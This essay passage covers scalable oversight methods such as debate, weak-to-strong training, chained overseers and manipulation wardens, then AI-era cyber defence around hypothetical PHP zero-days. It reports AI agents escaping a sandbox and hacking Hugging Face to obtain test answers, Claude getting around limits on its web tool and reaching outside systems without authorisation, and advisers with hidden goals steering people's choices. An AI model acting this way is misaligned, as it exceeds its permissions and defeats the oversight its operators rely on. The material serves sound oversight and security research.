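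Making proofs easier to produce removes much of the old objection that verification takes too many years of expert work. It doesn't supply the specification or the world model, so it helps most where both can be short. An engineer could ask for a proof that the software in an insulin pump never orders more than a fixed dose per hour, whatever an AI adviser recommends. She would still have to test the motor and the valve, but could do so on a bench. The proof would not prevent the adviser from choosing a bad dose below the limit, or from persuading a nurse to use a different pump.

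## Using strong AI systems to check other strong systems

A proof can show that an insulin pump won't exceed a fixed dose, but not that an AI adviser has chosen the right dose for a patient. A nurse who can't judge the dose herself can ask a second AI system what is wrong with the recommendation. The second system may only need to point out that the patient's kidneys are failing, which she can confirm from a blood test without having to trust the system.

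Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods intended to let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger AI system. In many of these methods the supervisor, like the nurse, gets help from an AI system that may be as strong as the one being checked. The supervisor then has to decide how far to trust the helper.

### Debate and weak-to-strong training

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than either of them. Suppose the question is whether a company can pay its debts, and the evidence is 5,000 pages of accounts. One system says the company can. The other points to a loan on page 3,212 that the first left out, and the judge only has to read that page. As in an interactive proof, she checks a small part of a case she couldn't have put together herself. But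 no theorem guarantees that she will catch a lie about the accounts, so debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. It also fails if the two systems cooperate to deceive her.

Later experiments gave the idea some support. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes 2024 work by Khan and colleagues in which some judges heard from only one AI adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judges agreed with it more often as it got stronger, so their accuracy fell. When two systems debated each other, judges reached more accurate verdicts as the debaters became more persuasive.

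Recchia and colleagues' own results were less encouraging. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them talk to GPT-4, which answered about 75% of the questions correctly. The participants knew it was right most of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

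An earlier experiment found that people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that the people's own knowledge probably explained part of the gain. For example, someone who knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right, will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85% without judging any arguments. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

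Weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, uses a weaker system as a teacher. The weak system labels examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger system on those labels. They hope that the strong system will learn the task and not the mistakes. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

(score with weak labels − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

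If the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong system scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, weak-to-strong training has recovered half the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97% of the gap on a set of chat data, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents could tell which methods worked because the researchers had the correct labels. A supervisor who needs weak-to-strong training because nobody knows the right answers can't measure how much of the gap she has recovered.

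### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap. They treat oversight as a game in which the overseen system tries to get past the overseer. Each model gets one Elo rating for each role, and the standard Elo formula converts the difference between the two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

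A model's rating in a game depends on its general capability *g*, but only within limits. Below some level *g*₁ the model can't play the game at all, and above some level *g*₂ it plays as well as anyone can. Between the two, its rating rises in a straight line:

rating = lowest rating + *α*(*g* − *g*₁)

where *α* is how many rating points each point of general capability adds. Engels and colleagues tested this on a simple game in which two players take turns to raise a count by 1 to 4, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 is sure to win, because the opponent must then say a number from 17 to 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning numbers too. The weakest models couldn't write programs that played well, and once a model had found the rule, being more capable didn't help it.

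The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then had models play four games that resemble oversight more closely, fitted lines to the ratings, and calculated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from extra capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
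|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a story that a third model narrates | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other estimates but barely better than a coin toss, whereas guessing almost never works in the other games. The estimates also fall as the capability gap grows. Even an overseer that gains more from each extra point of capability can still lose most games if it starts far enough behind.

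A more hopeful finding from the programming game is that the working faults hidden by more capable models were no harder to notice than those hidden by weaker models. The more capable models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. But the faults in the game were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

Researchers told the models to play the hostile side, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a company would keep control of a current system. Engels and colleagues' method is more useful, because a developer could apply it to her own checks to see whether stronger systems are getting past them more often.

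### A chain of overseers

If the capability gap is too large for one step, a supervisor can divide it into smaller ones. She has a trusted system check a slightly stronger one and, if that one passes, uses it to check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and their success estimates already assume the best number of steps.

More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point lead in the game against an equally capable opponent, and each point of general capability adds one rating point to either side. The chance that every step succeeds is then:

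| Number of steps | Total gap of 400 points | Total gap of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 6 | 44% | 31% |

Two steps are best for the smaller gap and four for the larger one, but oversight across the larger gap still has a two-thirds chance of failure. Using several steps helps here because the overseer has the advantage in this game when the two sides are equally capable. If the overseen system has that advantage instead, Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best, though its chance of success may be very low.

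If a chain has three steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all three will succeed about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so the third is just as likely to succeed whatever happened in the first two. That may be too optimistic. A system could pass its check with a small defect that makes it a slightly worse checker, and the next system could then pass with a larger one. If the three steps have success rates of 90%, 80% and 60%, the whole chain succeeds only 43% of the time. Dependence can also help. If one kind of problem defeats all three checks and nothing else defeats any of them, the chain succeeds 90% of the time.

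A developer who releases a new generation of systems each year would have to repeat the process each time. If any failure meant losing control for good, a 73% chance of success each year would fall to 53% over two years and 39% over three.

### Gaps in a superhuman program

These calculations also assume that a more capable system is a better checker, but a result from the board game Go gives reason to doubt this. The program KataGo plays Go far better than any person, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games, even though amateurs can beat those opponents. These opponents win by leading KataGo into a particular blunder, in which it builds a ring of stones and lets them surround it. KataGo keeps estimating a high probability of winning until long after it is too late to save the stones.

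People can learn the trick and use it to beat KataGo themselves. It also works against other superhuman Go programs, so a player who used one of them to check KataGo's evaluation of a position involving the trick might well get the same wrong answer. A beginner who had heard about the trick would check that position better.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training, and the resulting program beat the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. The researchers then trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds against attackers that adapted to it each time. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program,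 won 81% of games against it. This attacker did much worse when the program searched more deeply, though a different attacker still won 42% of games against a very deep search. Finally, the researchers built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and a version of the same attack beat that too.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. A defender can therefore repair known gaps, but an opponent can search for new ones.

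Checkers for language models can inherit gaps in a similar way. An activation oracle is a model trained to read another model's internal signals and describe them in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, who built oracles from two models with odd fixations, one on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but caught the other model's fixation. A company that checks a model with a copy of that model may have the same problem.

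### Advisers that warn people

A weaker checker can still be useful if its task is easier. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions with the help of an AI system, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In some conversations the system had a hidden goal, and it steered people to its target choice 65.4% of the time. For half of the participants, a second AI, the warden, read the conversation and privately warned them when it found signs of manipulation. The warnings reduced the rate to 30.4%, even though people were free to ignore them and the warden was an older, weaker model than the one it monitored.

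The warden helped least with hiring, where the reduction was 19 percentage points and could have been due to chance. It also raised false alarms. When the first system was honest, people with a warden chose what it recommended 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring conversations, the warden sometimes wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user.

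Whether the warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 conversations are manipulative. At the study's rates, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones, so it would be worth using only if a successful manipulation did at least 24 times as much harm as a spoiled decision. If the two were equally harmful, about one conversation in five would have to be manipulative to justify using the warden. These figures may overstate the harm from spoiled decisions, because people who refused an honest system access to a folder usually offered it a reasonable alternative, such as sending particular files.

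In simulations with AI systems in place of the people, wardens much weaker than the manipulator reduced its success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. But the manipulator in the human study couldn't see the warnings. A manipulator that had practised against the same warden might learn which arguments the warden fails to flag.

### Judging research with and without a score

AI developers would like AI systems to do safety research, including research on how to oversee stronger systems, but someone has to judge that research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge research by asking them which of two proposals experienced safety researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

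With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best score could be close to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so general capability doesn't seem to have made them good at this task.

The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. The experts' estimated agreement with each other was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised it by keeping only pairs whose scores clearly differed, and judgements that the experts felt strongly about after discussion. The models were therefore failing on the easier cases, at least by human standards.

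AI systems do much better when experiments can settle who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing time they needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. It could test an idea and use the result to try again, whereas a judge of proposals has to decide before anyone has run the experiment.

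AI agents have also made progress on safety problems where results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception and flattery of the user, without making the models less capable. The agents succeeded with all ten. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers' ideas.

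A system that searches for high scores may find a method that improves the score without fixing the problem. To guard against this, the researchers also checked the methods with tests they had withheld from the agents and with a separate tool that probes a model over long conversations. The best methods still worked in both checks, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents reduced the failures the tests measure, but weaker evidence about failures in a much stronger model that can recognise a test.

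frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can give tasks with an easily checked score even to an AI they don't trust. They still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and whether a method will keep working on smarter models. Those are closer to the judgements that models made badly in TASTE.

### When a checker is worth having

A second checker adds most when its weaknesses differ from those of the system it checks and of any other checker. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults, and 8% of all faults get past both. If their misses were independent, only 1% would. A supervisor can reduce this risk by choosing systems from different developers, trained on different data, or by adding a person or an ordinary program. The Go results show that using a different type of network may not be enough if the training is similar.

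It also helps if judging the work is easier than doing it. A warden can notice that an adviser is pushing one fund too hard without knowing which fund is best. Before relying on a checker, the supervisor should ask which of its findings she will be able to confirm herself. A reference to page 3,212 is useful even from a system she distrusts, because she can look it up, whereas a statement that the accounts look sound is only as reliable as the system that made it.

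She can measure some of the checker's mistakes by mixing in cases whose answers she knows. If it catches all 59 planted faults, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults like those. She learns nothing about kinds of fault she didn't think to plant. KataGo, for example, would have passed almost any test made from ordinary games. The planted cases also have to look like real work, or a capable checker may notice them and take more care.

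Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use known outcomes to adjust how cautious a system should be. Several weaker overseers compare each action that a strong agent proposes with a safe alternative, such as asking a person. The more their assessments differ between the two, the larger the penalty. The method then picks the action with the highest value of

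agent's score − *λ* × penalty

where *λ* is the level of caution. Suppose a small change to a program has a score of 5 and a penalty of 2, a sweeping change has a score of 8 and a penalty of 10, and asking a person has 0 for both. With *λ* at 0, the agent makes the sweeping change. With *λ* at 1 it makes the small one, and with *λ* at 3 it asks.

After each action, the supervisor finds out whether it did harm and adjusts *λ*. If she will accept harm from 5% of actions, she raises *λ* by 0.95 after a harmful action and lowers it by 0.05 after a harmless one. One harmful action in 20 leaves *λ* unchanged. If harm is more frequent, *λ* rises and the system becomes more cautious. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even against an adversary, provided that enough caution prevents the harm. In a test on programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger,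 hostile agent's rate of harm close to the target.

This works only if the supervisor finds out about the harm. If the agent can hide it, she will count harmful actions as harmless and keep lowering *λ*. Like the bank's limit on regret, the guarantee also applies to an average over many rounds, so it is little help to someone who can't tolerate a single serious failure.

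## Protecting computer networks against attackers who find flaws first

A hospital's booking website runs on software that other people wrote, which probably contains flaws nobody at the hospital knows about. An attacker who finds a serious enough one may be able to take over the server. If the software's makers don't know about the flaw either, security engineers call it a zero-day, because the makers have had zero days to fix it. The hospital's head of security has to protect patients' records against such flaws without knowing what they are.

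She faces an agent, so a flaw can matter even if it would almost never cause trouble by accident. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a program that accepts a kilobyte of input at a time. Of about 10^2,400 possible inputs, 10^100 make the program misbehave. Given a billion random inputs per second, it would not receive one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. Ten years without a failure therefore give the hospital little evidence that a program would withstand an attack.

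Someone defending a hospital's network can predict some of an attacker's aims, even though she can't predict which flaw he will use. A criminal gang wants money, so it will probably copy the patient records and threaten to publish them, or lock the hospital out of them until it pays. She can prepare for either without knowing how the gang will get in.

### One unfixed flaw is enough

Suppose the makers of a program have fixed 90% of its flaws. An attacker searches independently, so each flaw he finds has a 90% chance of being one they have already fixed. If he finds *n* flaws, the chance that all of them have been fixed is 0.9^*n*, which is about 35% for 10 flaws and about 0.5% for 50. AI helps the attacker because it can make the fiftieth flaw easy to find.

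| Share of his finds already fixed | He finds 10 and is left with none | He finds 50 and is left with none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The calculation depends on what share of the flaws this attacker can find are already fixed, which may differ from the share of all flaws that are fixed. If the defenders search first with the same AI model that he uses, they may have fixed 99% of the flaws he can find, even if the program has many others that neither side can find. If his model is much better than theirs, the share could be 50%, in which case he will almost certainly get in.

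People who search with similar tools can find the same flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. A researcher at the security company Calif reported them on 11 August 2026. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found both flaws in their own audits.

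Defenders can estimate how many flaws remain from the overlap between two teams' findings. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 50, so it probably finds about 40% of all flaws, which puts the total at around 100. Together the teams have found 70, leaving about 30. But if they use similar tools, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. With 35 flaws in common, the same method gives a total of about 57, and the teams would think they had missed only two even if many more remained.

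### How good the attackers' tools are

Published tests give the hospital some idea of the capability gap. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's best score on one hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, states that the company could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then developing. A model reaches that level if it can find zero-days and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a goal.

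On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. Its use of those two flaws is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because it could not have memorised them.

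OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. When testers tried to trick it into helping with an attack, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance may be lower, because a model that refuses one trick may refuse similar ones, and OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for misuse.

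An attacker can avoid such safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit this risk by removing cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a version without this filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering removed less skill than one generation of progress had added. Attackers could also train some of the missing skill back in.

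### What favours the defender

A software company can search its own code before releasing it, while an attacker usually has to wait for the release. The company can also remove whole classes of flaw at once, for example by switching to a programming language that prevents a common kind of mistake. Software that stops changing contains a finite number of flaws. Suppose a program has 100, and each month its makers find and fix a fifth of those that remain. After a year, about seven are left. If each month's update also adds five new flaws, the number will never fall much below 25. Defenders therefore gain a lot by not adding features they don't need, as Majumdar and Chavan's proof also implies.

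PHP's developers had both the code and an early warning. An outside audit in 2024 had found one of the two flaws, although the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains that the auditors had too little money to examine everything. Nobody then knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Each possible fix threatened to break other software, the few developers who understood the code were busy, and work stopped and restarted for months. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The audit had already found the older flaw, so the AI reviews mattered there mainly because they showed how dangerous it was, which finally made fixing it a priority.

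PHP's developers released the fix a day early, on 21 October, because Calif had accidentally published a video that revealed details of the flaws. The PHP Foundation complained that another company, Chainguard, had published the fix before the official release, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix, and PHP's developers no longer repair older versions. Another serious flaw became public two days after the release, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the developers were still preparing the fix for it in mid-November.

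A fix protects the hospital only after someone installs it. If PHP's developers have fixed 90% of the flaws an attacker can find, but the hospital has installed only half of those fixes, the hospital is protected against 45% of the flaws. If an attacker finds 10 flaws, the chance that the hospital is protected against all of them is about 1 in 3,000.

### Patching in a hurry

Installing every fix immediately is also risky. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a week in November 2026 when systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.

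The US government saw no sign of an attack or of any link between the failures, although so many in one week might look like the work of an agent. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer, well before the PHP release. By contrast, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the NSA's systems had failed to restart after staff patched them because of the PHP alert. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks gave a similar explanation, but *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) notes that the banks' account came from three anonymous sources.

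Waiting to install a fix is dangerous too, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers use AI to do this.

Suppose the hospital can install a fix today or test it for a week first. An untested fix has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs 100, and a tested one has a 0.5% chance, so testing saves 1.5 on average. A break-in would cost 1,000. If the chance of a break-in is *p* for each day of delay, waiting a week adds an expected loss of about 7,000*p*, so the hospital should install the fix at once if *p* is above roughly 0.02%. The daily chance was probably higher than that for a public website running PHP on 21 October, when the internet company Cloudflare was already seeing attempted attacks, and probably lower for a laboratory machine with no internet connection. The hospital can also install a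 fix on a few servers first and watch them for an hour, which will reveal many of the faults that a week of testing would.

### Defences that don't require knowing the attack

The hospital can reduce the harm from undiscovered flaws, most simply by running less software that outsiders can reach. If patients don't need to upload files to the booking site, removing that feature also removes its flaws. But the hospital needs a website, and it can't switch off an old server that everyone has forgotten.

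It can also give each program and person the fewest permissions they need. The booking program has to read and change appointments but doesn't have to read test results, so an attacker who takes it over shouldn't be able to read them either. This protection fails if the attacker finds another flaw that gives him more permissions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Staff who change jobs also often keep their old access, so permissions tend to accumulate.

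Separating networks keeps a break-in on the website from spreading to the scanners. The barrier can fail because of a simple mistake, as when Anthropic's supposedly isolated security tests turned out to have an internet connection. It can also have flaws of its own. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

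Memory-safe languages such as Rust remove a whole class of flaws. In an older language such as C, programmers have to track which parts of the computer's memory are in use, and a mistake can let an attacker overwrite something important. A memory-safe language checks this automatically. It doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as showing a patient someone else's records, and rewriting old software is expensive and can introduce new errors. The protection also depends on the software that runs the program. PHP programmers don't manage memory themselves, but PHP's core is written in C. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) attributes one of the October flaws to corrupted memory.

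If everything else fails, the hospital can restore its records from backups. It should keep the backups offline, so that attackers who control the network can't delete them, and practise restoring them, so that staff find any missing files before an emergency. Backups don't help against theft, because attackers can still publish what they have copied. Backups can also contain the attackers' changes. If the attackers were in the network for 40 days before anyone noticed, and the hospital keeps each backup for only 30 days, it has no copy from before the break-in.

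Like the defender of three sites, the hospital should spread its money across several of these measures, because an attacker will look for the one it neglected.

### Making fewer assumptions

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers now apply this principle to security in general. If a spy learns the key, the owner can choose a new one in seconds, but replacing a whole system may take years. A more capable attacker may also work out the design from how the system behaves, so hiding the design gives less protection against such an attacker.

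Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require defenders to publish everything. PHP's developers had good reason to keep the details of the flaws secret until users could install a fix. The principle also doesn't protect a hospital whose keys leak, for instance because an employee emailed them to a stranger.

Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary paranoia from what Schneier called the security mindset. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks each one, while someone with the security mindset looks for assumptions that could be wrong and tries to design a system that doesn't need them.

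Yudkowsky gives the example of a file of users' passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker might find a way to make it do so. Hiding seven keys would add little, because someone who can read two hidden files can probably read the other five, and the extra code may contain a flaw that lets the attacker in.

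It is safer for the computer to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a one-way calculation, which is easy to do but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords. But he can guess an obvious one, such as "password", and he may be able to read a password while the user is logging in, so the hospital should still protect the file and the computer.

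Yudkowsky also recommends removing failures that look harmless. Some companies sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed nobody would receive the replies. Someone registered the domain and received bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have prevented this by using a domain they controlled, even without foreseeing it.

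However, Yudkowsky doubts that rules can teach this way of thinking, so a hospital can't easily tell whether its software suppliers have it. It can at least ask each supplier to list every assumption its product's security depends on. A shorter list isn't always better because, as Yudkowsky points out, two true assumptions are better than one false one.

### When the defender's own AI works around a restriction

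The hospital may also run AI agents inside its own network, perhaps to look for flaws. Anthropic's October 2026 report lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required payment or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the cases much less severe than those it had reported in the summer. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

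The number of such cases a company knows about depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records that found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. A fourth case was in records the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no more cases as serious. The larger search is reassuring, but the reviewer was another copy of Claude and could have shared the agents' blind spots.

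After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether its models would attack nearby security systems when they couldn't solve a task. Its previous model, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Bilge argues that such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove it lacks one. Running them can also be dangerous, because the model needs access to a computer and may break out.

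Yudkowsky would let an AI system use only methods that its operator has approved, instead of blocking those the operator thinks are dangerous. If a hospital gives an agent a list of permitted websites, the agent can't use a route that nobody thought to block. This fails if a permitted site forwards the agent's requests to other sites. The agent also has to wait for approval whenever it needs something new.

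### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Attackers seem likely to gain in the short run. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Even a perfect fix takes time to reach millions of computers, and the attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable.

Others argue that defenders will do better if they get the best models first. In June 2026, after US government restrictions led Anthropic to suspend access to a model, more than a hundred technology executives asked officials to lift the ban. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". Many of their companies buy or sell such tools, so they had a commercial interest too. Moonshot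 makes a similar case for open-weight models, which let more organisations check their own software. But those models are equally available to attackers, who don't have to test a fix before using the flaws they find.

In the long run, AI could help defenders by finding most of the flaws in important programs, rewriting old code in safer languages and helping to prove that small parts of it are correct. An attacker would then have little left to find. But defenders would have to remove flaws faster than new software adds them, and AI is also making software easier to write. Hospitals also keep some equipment for decades after its makers stop updating it. A more capable attacker may find flaws that the defenders' models can't detect, and can still try to deceive the staff.

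Existing measurements don't settle the disagreement. McAfee quotes the journalist Nicole Perlroth's figures that people are finding flaws at three times last year's rate, and that the average time until attackers exploit one has fallen to minus seven days. A negative time means that attackers used the flaw before the software's maker released a fix. But the average can be negative even if most attacks come after the fix. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is minus seven, yet a hospital that installs fixes within two days would be safe from nine of the ten attacks. The number of flaws found is also ambiguous, because it rises whether attackers or defenders find them.

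More useful measures would be the share of exploited flaws that defenders had already fixed and the time it takes half of all vulnerable computers to get a fix. Counts of outages caused by fixes would show the harm faster patching can do. To test the long-run argument, researchers could search the same unchanged program with each new generation of AI models. If each generation finds fewer new flaws than the last, the supply may be running out. If each finds as many as before, whoever gets the next model first will have a supply of flaws that nobody else knows about.
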